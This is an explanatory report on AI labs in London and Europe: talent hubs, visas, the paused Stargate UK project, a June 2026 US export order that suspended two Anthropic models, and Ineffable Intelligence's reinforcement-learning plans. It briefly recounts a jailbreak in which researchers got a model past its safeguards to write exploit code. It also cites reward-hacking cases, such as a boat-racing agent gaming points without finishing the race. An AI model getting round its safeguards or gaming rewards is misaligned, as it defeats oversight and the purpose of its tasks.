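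Paris has the strongest claim to be a second centre for research. France trains excellent mathematicians, Meta has had an AI research lab in the city since 2015, and DeepMind has an office there. But Paris has lacked an employer of DeepMind's size whose staff other companies can recruit.

Zurich is smaller but unusually strong for its size, with the technical university ETH and a Google engineering centre of several thousand people. Anthropic is renting 2,500 square metres there for about 150 workplaces, according to a report on the site FinanzNachrichten (*Presse*). Its London building is six times as big. Losing three people would hardly matter in London, but it can set back a hub as small as Zurich. In December 2024 OpenAI hired three well-known researchers from DeepMind's Zurich office to open its own office there, and about seven months later Meta hired all three.

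Munich has two large universities, a strong base of engineering companies, and offices of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which exist largely to serve German business. No frontier lab has developed in the city, so researchers there have fewer local employers to move to.

Dublin, OpenAI's European headquarters, may become the company's largest rival site to London. In October OpenAI announced 200 more jobs there and a laboratory for applied AI, bringing its planned Irish hiring to 450 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*). It already had more than 120 staff in Ireland, and the Irish government's investment agency is supporting the expansion (Telecompaper, *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin*). If OpenAI carries out both plans, it could have about as many people in Dublin as in London. London's advantage is much clearer in research than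 in AI employment generally.

None of these cities is close to replacing America for either company. Anthropic said in July that it would double its New York staff to 1,000 this year, and New York was already its largest office outside San Francisco (TMTPost's *消息称Anthropic扩张美国纽约办公室，员工规模将翻番至1000人*).

### Visas on both sides of the Atlantic

A cluster that recruits worldwide depends on immigration rules. London's clearest disadvantage against its European rivals is that EU citizens have needed a visa to take a job in Britain since 2021. They can move to Paris or Munich without permission, and to Zurich with little trouble.

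Britain offers researchers two main visa routes. The Skilled Worker visa ties a person to a sponsoring employer and, since July 2025, has normally required a salary of at least £41,700. The Global Talent visa requires no job offer, and its holders can apply to settle after as little as three years. It is more useful for a cluster because holders can move between labs or found a company.

At 2025 rates, an adult applying for a five-year Global Talent visa paid £766 for the application and £1,035 a year for the health surcharge, a charge for using the National Health Service. The surcharge for all five years is due in advance, so the upfront cost was £5,941. A couple with two children paid about £21,000.

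OpenAI could cover that with about ten days of its average London salary, but for a university researcher on £42,000 it is half a year's pay. British visa costs therefore do little to stop American labs from hiring from abroad, but they hurt the universities and young companies that compete with those labs. In 2025 the government set up a £54 million fund, spread over five years, to bring leading researchers and their teams to Britain. OpenAI's British company spent almost five times that amount on its staff that year.

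In September 2025 President Trump tightened the US visa system by ordering employers to pay $100,000 with each new H-1B petition for a worker outside the country. The order was initially set to last a year. The H-1B is the standard visa for foreign professionals, and a lottery decides who gets most of them. The payment is small for a frontier lab, at about 3% of the annual cost of OpenAI's average London employee. Since early 2026 the lottery has also favoured applicants with higher salaries, which helps the frontier labs. Star researchers can often avoid the payment by using the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability.

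So the American visa changes probably did not force OpenAI or Anthropic to hire in London. They may have had more effect on researchers' choices. Someone with a family has to weigh the risk that the rules will change again after they have sold a house and moved. The collapse in the number of scholars moving to the United States is consistent with that, though pay, politics or better jobs at home could also explain it.

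### How ministers courted Anthropic

Early in 2026 the British government saw a chance to win over Anthropic, which had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In March the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricts how other military suppliers can work with it. According to The National, the US government had never before applied that label to a company.

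London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, encouraging him to expand in the city. Officials at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a dual stock listing, in which Anthropic's shares would trade in London as well as New York. They planned to present these to Amodei when he visited in late May, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Code Mastery Centre's *Anthropic's Bold Move* (2026).

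Anthropic announced the larger office in mid-April, about two weeks after that report and well before the visit. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, called it "a vote of confidence in British expertise", as City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reports. A company seldom finds and leases a building for 800 people in two weeks, so Anthropic was probably looking before officials had finished their list. Wilkinson thought the dispute could have brought the expansion forward and might also be a signal to Washington. She added that talent and economics meant "it could likely have happened in the next few years" anyway.

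A London listing would have benefited Britain more than the office, because British investors could have bought the shares more easily. But it would not have changed which government has authority over Anthropic, and the London staff would still work for an American parent.

Britain could also offer the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. Most other European countries had no equivalent. In April the institute published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. The British government was one of the few in Europe with access. Anthropic said it would work more closely with the institute as part of its expansion. OpenAI also has an agreement with the institute, which the company says includes a programme for sharing technical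 information.

The institute can attract labs in two ways. A company that wants governments to take its warnings seriously benefits from a state tester skilled enough to check them. The institute also brings safety specialists to London, and Anthropic's researchers there work on many of the same problems. But a lab can have its models tested without a London office, so the specialists are more likely than the testing to affect where it hires.

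The institute's remit has shifted with politics. In February 2025 the government changed its name from AI Safety Institute, dropped its work on social harms such as bias, and gave it a team on criminal misuse. Fortune (2025) wrote that the institute no longer seemed to focus on AI running out of control. The government announced an agreement with Anthropic on public services and science the same day, so the change evidently did not deter a company known for its concern with safety.

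### The objection from pay

American labs may be taking people whom British start-ups and universities need. Constantin writes that they are pushing up pay for the people British start-ups are trying to hire. OpenAI's British company spent £258 million on staff in 2025, up from £60.7 million in 2024, according to its accounts. The 2025 total included £87.3 million in wages and salaries, or about £794,000 per person, and £168 million in share awards.

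A few senior researchers with very large awards can pull these averages far above what most employees get. The cost of the shares also depends on OpenAI's valuation, and staff may not be able to sell them for years, since chief executive Sam Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026. But the cash salary alone is many times what a British professor earns, and well above the roughly £500,000 per person that DeepMind's staff costs suggest.

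Pay outside research is high too. In October Anthropic advertised for an administrative assistant in London at £145,000 (Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic offers £145k for London personal assistant amid AI agent boom*). In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised the same amount as the maximum package for its most senior technical staff. The government is trying to use the institute to attract the labs, but the labs can hire away its best people for several times their current pay.

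Start-ups also compete with the labs for space. Fewer than 1% of prime offices in the City and the West End are vacant, according to City AM, and prime West End rents have risen 68% in six years. AI firms are only part of the cause. They took about a sixth of the space leased in central London in the second quarter, according to the broker CBRE, although JLL, another broker, puts their share at up to a third.

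The usual reply is that hubs later produce founders. DeepMind is the best evidence, since its former staff have founded or led Mistral, Latent Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. They learned to build large models with Google's money, which prepared them to run these companies in a way no university could have. OpenAI's and Anthropic's London researchers might do the same in the 2030s, and they would also have shares to sell.

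This reply is sound but incomplete, because in DeepMind's case the new companies took a long time to appear. Google bought the lab in 2014, but Mistral didn't start until 2023 and Ineffable Intelligence until 2026. A start-up that can't hire a machine learning engineer this year gains nothing from companies that may appear in ten years. Founders can also leave, as did the two DeepMind veterans who started Reflection AI in the United States.

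The size of the talent drain is easier to judge than its long-term return. Some 320 researchers is a small number for a country of Britain's size, and many will come from DeepMind or from abroad, so hiring them does not directly take staff from British start-ups. The loss could still be serious in the few specialities where only dozens of people have trained a model at the largest scale. A new British frontier lab would need those people and would have to match American offers or persuade them to accept less.

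### Why OpenAI hired in Britain but stopped building there

OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its main data-centre project in Britain, a week before announcing its King's Cross office. The project, in north-east England, was a joint plan with the British data-centre company Nscale and the chipmaker Nvidia, announced in September 2025. It was to start with up to 8,000 advanced chips and possibly grow to 31,000.

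OpenAI blamed high energy costs and an unfavourable regulatory environment, according to RTÉ. The National says the regulatory concern was copyright, because the government had said it would not allow AI companies to use copyrighted works. OpenAI called the move a pause, but The National describes the plans as "abandoned", and Greenberg, in *OpenAI Announces Permanent Office in London*, writes that OpenAI was "dropping" them. OpenAI appears not to have resumed the project or set a date for doing so.

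British industrial users paid about 26p per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2023, according to the government's international comparison, while American ones paid about 6.5p. French and German prices were also well below Britain's. A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, which at those prices would cost about £228 million in Britain and £57 million in the United States. A very large customer would negotiate a better rate than the average, so the real gap is probably smaller, but it would recur every year.

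British electricity is expensive partly because gas-fired power stations often set the wholesale price and bills include charges for the grid and for past support to renewable energy. The government has promised cheaper power and quicker planning decisions in "AI growth zones", one of which covers the Stargate site.

Developers also have to wait for a grid connection. A large data centre needs a link to the high-voltage network, and by 2025 developers in the queue for one were asking for more power than the whole country uses at its peak. Many of those projects will never go ahead, but they still delay the others, and developers of large sites often get connection dates in the 2030s. Chips are outdated within a few years, so a company ready to invest now will usually build where power is already available. OpenAI did not give the grid as a reason for its pause.

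An office has none of these problems. OpenAI's 544 people will fit into 88,500 square feet in King's Cross and use about as much electricity as other office workers. They can run experiments remotely on machines in Texas.

The loss of Stargate UK matters less for the frontier than it might seem. OpenAI intended the site mainly for inference, so that public services, banks and other customers with strict rules about data could use its models from servers in Britain. Even if each of the 31,000 chips did the work of three H100s, the site would have held about half a percent of the world's AI compute. Britain also lost some evidence that it could host much more compute.

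Researchers in London who work for American labs depend on computers and models that the United States controls. In June 2026, a US export order cut off Anthropic's foreign staff from two of the company's models.

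## The June 2026 export order that suspended two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5, the publicly available model, stayed off for nineteen days. Politicians across Europe took this as proof that the continent needs advanced AI of its own.

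### From release to restoration

Anthropic had released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for general use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each of its conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of companies and agencies could use it, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers do.

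The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a senior White House official who told Politico that the administration then begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

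The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic disabled both models within hours, but its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

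Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, spent the weekend seeking an exemption. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web, *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). On Sunday 14 June, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that the Commission was examining the consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). On Monday, Anthropic staff met Commerce Department officials in Washington.

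Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump at the G7 summit in France that week, and Trump later said he no longer considered the company a security threat. The Commission meanwhile took its case to the White House, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported on 25 June. Anthropic had been willing to give the EU access, but Brussels now had to persuade the American government.

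Lutnick eased the controls for US institutions first. On 26 June he let more than 100 of them use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and extended this to Anthropic's foreign employees (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026)). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic was still discussing with the government the timing of access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners abroad.

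The evidence suggests that Washington overreacted. Anthropic tested eight other models, some much weaker, and all eight could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that result, but nearly 80 security specialists also wrote to the government that its models were good at finding flaws, though not uniquely so. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that prompted the alarm was misleading.

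### How an export control reaches an online model

US export law covers technology as well as goods, and technology includes information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company, in a private "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global (2026)).

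The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. If a company in California releases controlled technology to a French engineer in the same office, the law treats this as an export to France. US citizens and permanent residents are exempt. The rule has no exception for employees of the company that made the technology, so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff.

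It is much less clear whether answering a prompt counts as an export. The user sends text and gets text back, and the model's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Commerce concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

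Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation, or training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because of how the rules treat a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

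*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that Commerce could treat some of a model's answers as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build a cyberattack tool. But this would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The order also went further than Lutnick's stated reason justified. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026)). The rule he used is about such services, but he applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians and Britons. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked him for the evidence on 18 June. Legion, a legal technology start-up that used Fable 5 and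 has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little time to test his theory.

### What the order means for researchers in London

The order's legal basis was strongest as applied to Anthropic's own researchers. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both treat the weights as the clearest example of controlled technology in a model, so giving a foreign employee direct access to them is probably an export, even if answering a customer's question is not.

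The order would still have applied to a British researcher from Anthropic's London office who moved to San Francisco on a work visa, because a work visa does not make someone a permanent resident. The nationality rule did not apply to an American colleague in London. But Lutnick's letter also covered sending the model out of the United States, so copying the weights to a British server would have needed a licence regardless of who used them.

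Anthropic's foreign staff could still use the older models, but those are a poor substitute when the job is to improve the newest one. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) compares a lasting ban to telling Anthropic to stop developing models. Foreigners do so much of the work at American labs that keeping such a ban would hurt American companies. This probably explains why Lutnick exempted Anthropic's staff after two weeks, before he exempted any ally. But he could send OpenAI or Google a similar letter at any time, and their London researchers would then depend on an exemption too.

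The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, sees an opportunity for European labs to hire foreign developers away from American companies. It also admits in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) that few employers in France offer work at the frontier. For a researcher in London, two weeks of uncertainty are unlikely to outweigh the pay at an American lab, but repeated orders might.

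### What European users lost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when it was suspended, so few people can have come to depend on it. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model and British companies testing it. He names none of them in the statement as Bracy quotes it. The Next Web writes that hospitals and financial firms had integrated Fable 5 into their workflows, which is hard to believe after three days unless they had early access.

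Organisations that defend computer networks had more to lose. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the order blocked it days later. The Next Web names NATO and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, among those cut off, but also describes ENISA as still in talks. The agency may therefore have lost promised access rather than a tool it was using. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

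Most other users had good substitutes. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K2.7 were still available, and AI Frontiers considers GPT-5.5 comparable to Fable 5. It therefore expected only a modest economic loss for Europe in the short run, except in some kinds of cyber defence. In that field, according to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts.

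### The argument from revocable access

European politicians worried more about a future suspension than about these losses. They expected banks, hospitals and armed forces to come to depend on advanced AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said it was infrastructure as essential as electricity and that others could unplug it. The US government had just shown that it could withdraw an American model overnight without consulting its allies, and it had refused Britain an exemption. The politicians concluded that essential services should not rely on a model that another government could take away, and that Europe therefore needed its own lab. In France, the right-wing leader Jordan Bardella urged support for Mistral.

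The risk varies by user. A bank mostly needs a model that works every day, and it can protect itself with a second supplier kept ready. Banks are in more danger if they all rely on the same model, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. A hospital that uses AI to write letters can manage for a week with an older model or none, but if its doctors use AI to read scans, it needs a replacement it has already tested.

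Cyber defence and the armed forces are harder to protect this way, because an opponent may have the best model when they do not. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the most capable models now go into drones, counter-drone defence and cyber security, and that these decide who wins wars (quoted by Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). An ally's army might also need a model for an operation that Washington opposes.

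Christakis accepts that Europe is dependent but denies that the order was a "kill switch" aimed at it. By his account, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, Americans included. When that failed, they had no obvious legal power to order a full withdrawal. The emergency powers behind American sanctions require a threat from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production, so it is poorly suited to recalling a product. Export controls were available at once, and they target foreigners by design. In the 1990s the United States likewise restricted exports of strong encryption while Americans remained free to use it.

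The French council reads the same order as a deliberate move against non-Americans and an extension of the effort to contain China. It points out that American sanctions have already cut off a French judge at the International Criminal Court from American digital services. That case shows that Washington is willing to use digital services against individual Europeans, but it does little to explain why Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Christakis explains the first two weeks better, because if officials had wanted to keep the models for Americans, they would not have begun by asking Anthropic to withdraw them from everyone.

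His reading fits the end of June less well. Every organisation on the list to get Mythos 5 back on 26 June was American, and by then Lutnick had found "appropriate safeguards" for trusted partners. European defenders had to wait longer for a tool that American companies were already using. Caution could still be the reason, since Semafor reports that officials worried about a Glasswing partner with links to China. But the legal instrument no longer explains why Europeans waited longer, because Lutnick chose whom to put on the list.

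The argument from revocable access holds in either case, since a hospital that loses its model is harmed whatever Washington intended. But Christakis's reading leaves more room for a remedy short of building a lab. If the problem was bad procedure, the United States could agree to warn its allies, exempt their cyber defenders, and act only on jailbreaks above a certain severity. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a severity scale that would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it. However, such an agreement would protect allies only as long as Washington kept to it.

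A European lab would not remove the problem for everyone either. Christakis notes that European authorities with a credible warning about a dangerous model would also have come under pressure to act. If the model were French, an order from Paris could cut off British hospitals. This is a stronger argument for a national lab, or at least shared control over a European one, than for a lab somewhere in Europe. It is not an argument for hosting American models in European data centres, which the French council says would not stop Washington from switching them off.

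### Would a European model have filled the gap?

A European model some months behind the frontier would have made little difference in June 2026. The US export order suspended two models, both from Anthropic, and anyone who could manage with a slightly weaker model already had several to choose from.

Cyber defenders needed something better than these substitutes, and a European model would probably not have been good enough either. In 2025, Negele and colleagues found that European models were six to twelve months behind the frontier. At that lag, the best European model of June 2026 would have matched the world's best model from some point between June and December 2025. Anthropic first let selected organisations use a Mythos model in April 2026, so a European lab would have had to be within about two months of the frontier to offer anything similar by June.

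A slightly dated European model would be far more useful if Washington withdrew every American model at once. Hospitals and banks could keep working with it, though with somewhat worse results. They could also download a Chinese open-weight model and keep running that. The European model's advantage would be mostly trust. It would also offer some assurance of future versions, since Chinese companies could stop publishing theirs. A ban this broad would cost American companies a large part of their revenue, which makes it much less likely than another order like the one in June.

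Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should race. She told Nolan that closing a gap of a few percentage points might not justify the cost, and she favours smaller models that run in smaller data centres. That approach would suit hospitals and banks quite well, but it would leave cyber defenders and armed forces dependent on American models for the tasks where a small lead matters most.

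### Early access since June

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for new models. Developers can show a model to the government up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get it early. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* says security agencies are to build a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualify.

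Since June, companies have had good reason to join the government's voluntary scheme. Kessler told Congress that they now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Anthropic promised designated US agencies more early access to its models and safeguards. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly completed the rules in early August but did not publish them, so foreign governments cannot look up when, or on what conditions, their own agencies will get a model.

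Britain had been the best placed of the allies because its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's models, including Fable 5, before release. Anthropic left the institute out of this testing for the first time with Mythos 5.1, which it launched for approved partners on 1 September (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Only selected American organisations could use the model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. ENISA, which was just starting on Mythos 5, did not get the new version either.

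In late September the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies to stop giving the institute their models, saying that American authorities should test American systems first. It had reversed its position by 12 October, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which relies on a report in The Telegraph. Kommersant presents the restriction on Mythos 5.1 as a result of the White House request. But Anthropic had launched the model weeks before the request, so it either chose the restriction itself or had already heard what officials wanted.

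Washington withdrew Britain's permission for early access and restored it within about three weeks. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, said in September that any British AI strategy that relies on the UK's AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious" (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The AI Security Institute can test the models it receives, but it cannot require an American company to provide one before release.

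## Ineffable Intelligence, a new London lab with the British state as a shareholder

The British government has also begun buying shares in AI companies to make the country less reliant on AI from abroad. Its best-known holding is Ineffable Intelligence, a London company run by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind. The company aims to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, without training it on anything people have written.

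Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set the company up in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind, and by February Rose no longer had significant control, according to company records that Kahn examined. In April Silver raised $1.1 billion (£814 million) in what was then Europe's largest seed round, a start-up's first big sale of shares. The round valued the company at $5.1 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*. Two Californian venture capital firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the round. UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round* lists Nvidia, Google, Index and the Swedish firm EQT among the other investors, along with two arms of the British state: the Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank, which helps companies find finance.

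Three of the six people who received the title of cofounder in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that played the video game StarCraft II at the level of the best humans. Of these three, Junhyuk Oh runs reinforcement learning and Wojciech Czarnecki runs the science team. In *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, Constantin (2026) sees this as an attempt to rebuild a particular DeepMind team from the years before Gemini came to dominate the lab's work. Heather Gorham came from Flying Fish, a Seattle venture firm that was the company's first investor. She had approached Silver in early 2024, two years before he left DeepMind.

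Ineffable has no revenue either, so it is spending its investors' money. On 16 June it chose Google Cloud as its "preferred" supplier of compute. It will use one of the largest clusters of Google's A5X machines, which contain Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, according to Google Cloud (2026).

### Where Ineffable is located

Ineffable has its headquarters in London and is recruiting its researchers there. Its computing cluster belongs to Google, an American company, and Google did not give its location in the announcement.

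British ownership of Ineffable may be higher than the list of investors suggests. If the $5.1 billion valuation includes the new money, the April investors bought about 22% of the company (1.1 ÷ 5.1). Silver, his staff and the earliest backers hold the other 78%, though it is unclear how they divide it. Their share will shrink as the company raises more money, to about 40% if new investors buy a fifth of the company in each of three further rounds. Venture investors also usually negotiate vetoes over decisions such as a sale of the company, so they can have more influence than their shares alone would give them.

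English law governs the company. The American rule that cut off Anthropic's foreign employees in June would not normally apply to a British company's staff working in London on technology they developed themselves. But the US government could order Google to stop serving Ineffable, and it controls exports of Nvidia's chips.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaProof

Silver argues that large language models can't reach superintelligence because they only recombine what people have written. Ineffable intends to train a program that acts in simulated worlds and observes the results. Silver calls this agent a "superlearner". Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin of Sequoia describe the method as "no pre-training, no human data" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

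In reinforcement learning, the reward is just a number, and the agent adjusts itself to increase the total it can expect from that point on:

total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the reward at one step, and γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. In Go, the reward is zero until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The agent must work out which of its hundred or more moves led to that result.

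AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began with human data. It learned to imitate strong amateurs from about 30 million positions in their games, and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017 DeepMind dropped the human games. The new version, AlphaGo Zero, knew only the rules and started with random moves. A neural network looked at the board, gave each possible move a probability and forecast who would win. A search then used the network to explore what might follow from each move, and the program played the move that the search favoured. After each game, DeepMind's training procedure changed the network to reduce this error:

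error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the network's forecast of it. For each move, π is the share of the search devoted to it and p is the probability the network had given it. The first part shrinks as the forecasts improve, and the second shrinks as the network learns to favour the moves that the search chose. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually a little better than the network's first guess, so the network can improve by imitating them. A better network then makes the search better, and the cycle repeats.

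Removing the human games raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by at most about 330 points, a large gain that is enough to win nearly nine games in ten. Huang and Lin credit the change with the whole rise from about 3,700 to more than 5,000, but DeepMind had improved the network and the training method at the same time. AlphaGo Master, which had nearly all of these improvements but began with human games, reached about 4,860, roughly 330 points lower than the program trained without them.

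AlphaZero, announced later in 2017, used the same method to master chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. AlphaProof then applied it to mathematics, writing proofs in Lean, a computer language in which a program can check every step. In 2024 it solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

But AlphaProof relied on human writing. It started from a language model trained on text, and its practice problems came from about a million problems written by people and translated into Lean by another model. AlphaStar had also begun by imitating human players. DeepMind didn't need human data for board games, but used it again for more complicated tasks. These systems show that reinforcement learning can take a program beyond human examples, but they don't show that it can work without those examples outside simple games.

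The leading American labs also use reinforcement learning after training their models on text, and such models have found mathematical results that no human had written down. This is evidence against the claim that a model trained on text can only recombine it. Silver could still be right that human text limits a model in the long run, but his rivals can use both methods.

### Why games are easier than the world

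Go is almost ideal for learning by trial and error. Its rules fit into a short program and clearly determine who won, so a computer can simulate the game exactly and play it millions of times. In self-play the opponent is always about as good as the learner, so the learner wins often enough to find out what works but still loses enough to have more to learn.

Proofs have some of these advantages. Lean accepts or rejects each proof, and a persuasive but faulty argument won't pass. But the agent has no opponent that improves along with it, so someone has to supply problems of the right difficulty. An agent that knows nothing will almost never prove a hard theorem by luck. Without a proof, it gets no reward and learns nothing, which helps explain why DeepMind started AlphaProof from a language model.

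Now suppose the task is to find a better treatment for asthma. No computer can simulate a patient well enough to replace a trial, and a trial takes years. People also disagree about what "better" means, since a drug may work well but have unpleasant side effects. The designers could reward something easier to measure, but agents are good at getting the reward without doing the job. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

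Simulated worlds also reintroduce human knowledge, because people write them. An agent in a physics simulator can find a new way to build a bridge, but it can't discover a law of physics that the programmers left out. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. It would need to run real experiments, which are far slower and more expensive than games of Go.

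Silver proposed an answer in a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They want agents to learn from measurements of the real world, such as a person's heart rate, a student's exam results or the carbon dioxide in the air. Users would say over time whether they liked the outcome, and the system would adjust which measurements it rewards. This would greatly widen the range of tasks agents could learn. However, feedback from people is slow, and an agent rewarded for a student's exam results might try to get the exam paper in advance instead of teaching the student.

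Ineffable also expects its agent to rediscover language. If the agent invents its own language, people won't be able to ask it questions until someone teaches it English or translates. A lab like this could make a scientific breakthrough and still have no replacement to offer a hospital that had lost access to an American model.

### Whether a new method lets latecomers in

Existing labs have spent years collecting text, licensing books, paying experts to write examples and recording how their users behave. An agent that learns from its own experience needs none of this data. If the method works, a new lab with the right people could start level with Google. Silver has some of the best people in the field. This argument for a European lab with a new method is more plausible than the argument for copying ChatGPT several years late.

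But a lack of compute keeps most latecomers out, rather than a lack of text, much of which is free on the web. Silver's method also needs a lot of compute. AlphaZero created its own data by playing 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's chips. Google Cloud says learning from experience requires "enormous computational scale", because the system has to generate, judge and learn from its experience all at once. Google Cloud has an interest in saying this, but Silver signed up for one of its largest clusters.

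Ineffable's $1.1 billion would pay for only a small share of the world's AI computing power. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour, the money would cover about 63,000 of them for a year, or about 0.4% of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and leave nothing for salaries. The world total is growing fast, so the same sum buys a smaller share each year.

The method therefore seems to need less data but more compute, at least at first. The amount of compute could fall later. In 2019 an open Go program called KataGo overtook Facebook's strong copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the compute. But reductions like this come after somebody has shown that a method works, and anyone can use them. If Ineffable succeeds, Google can hire some of its people, read whatever it publishes and run the method on far more machines.

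Silver's advantage would then last only until the large labs copied him, but they can be slow to act. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI was the first to build a hugely popular product with it. Google had a search business to protect, and the work of shipping Gemini could similarly delay it now. Such a delay might give a new lab a year or two, which could be enough to raise much more money.

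### AMI Labs in Paris

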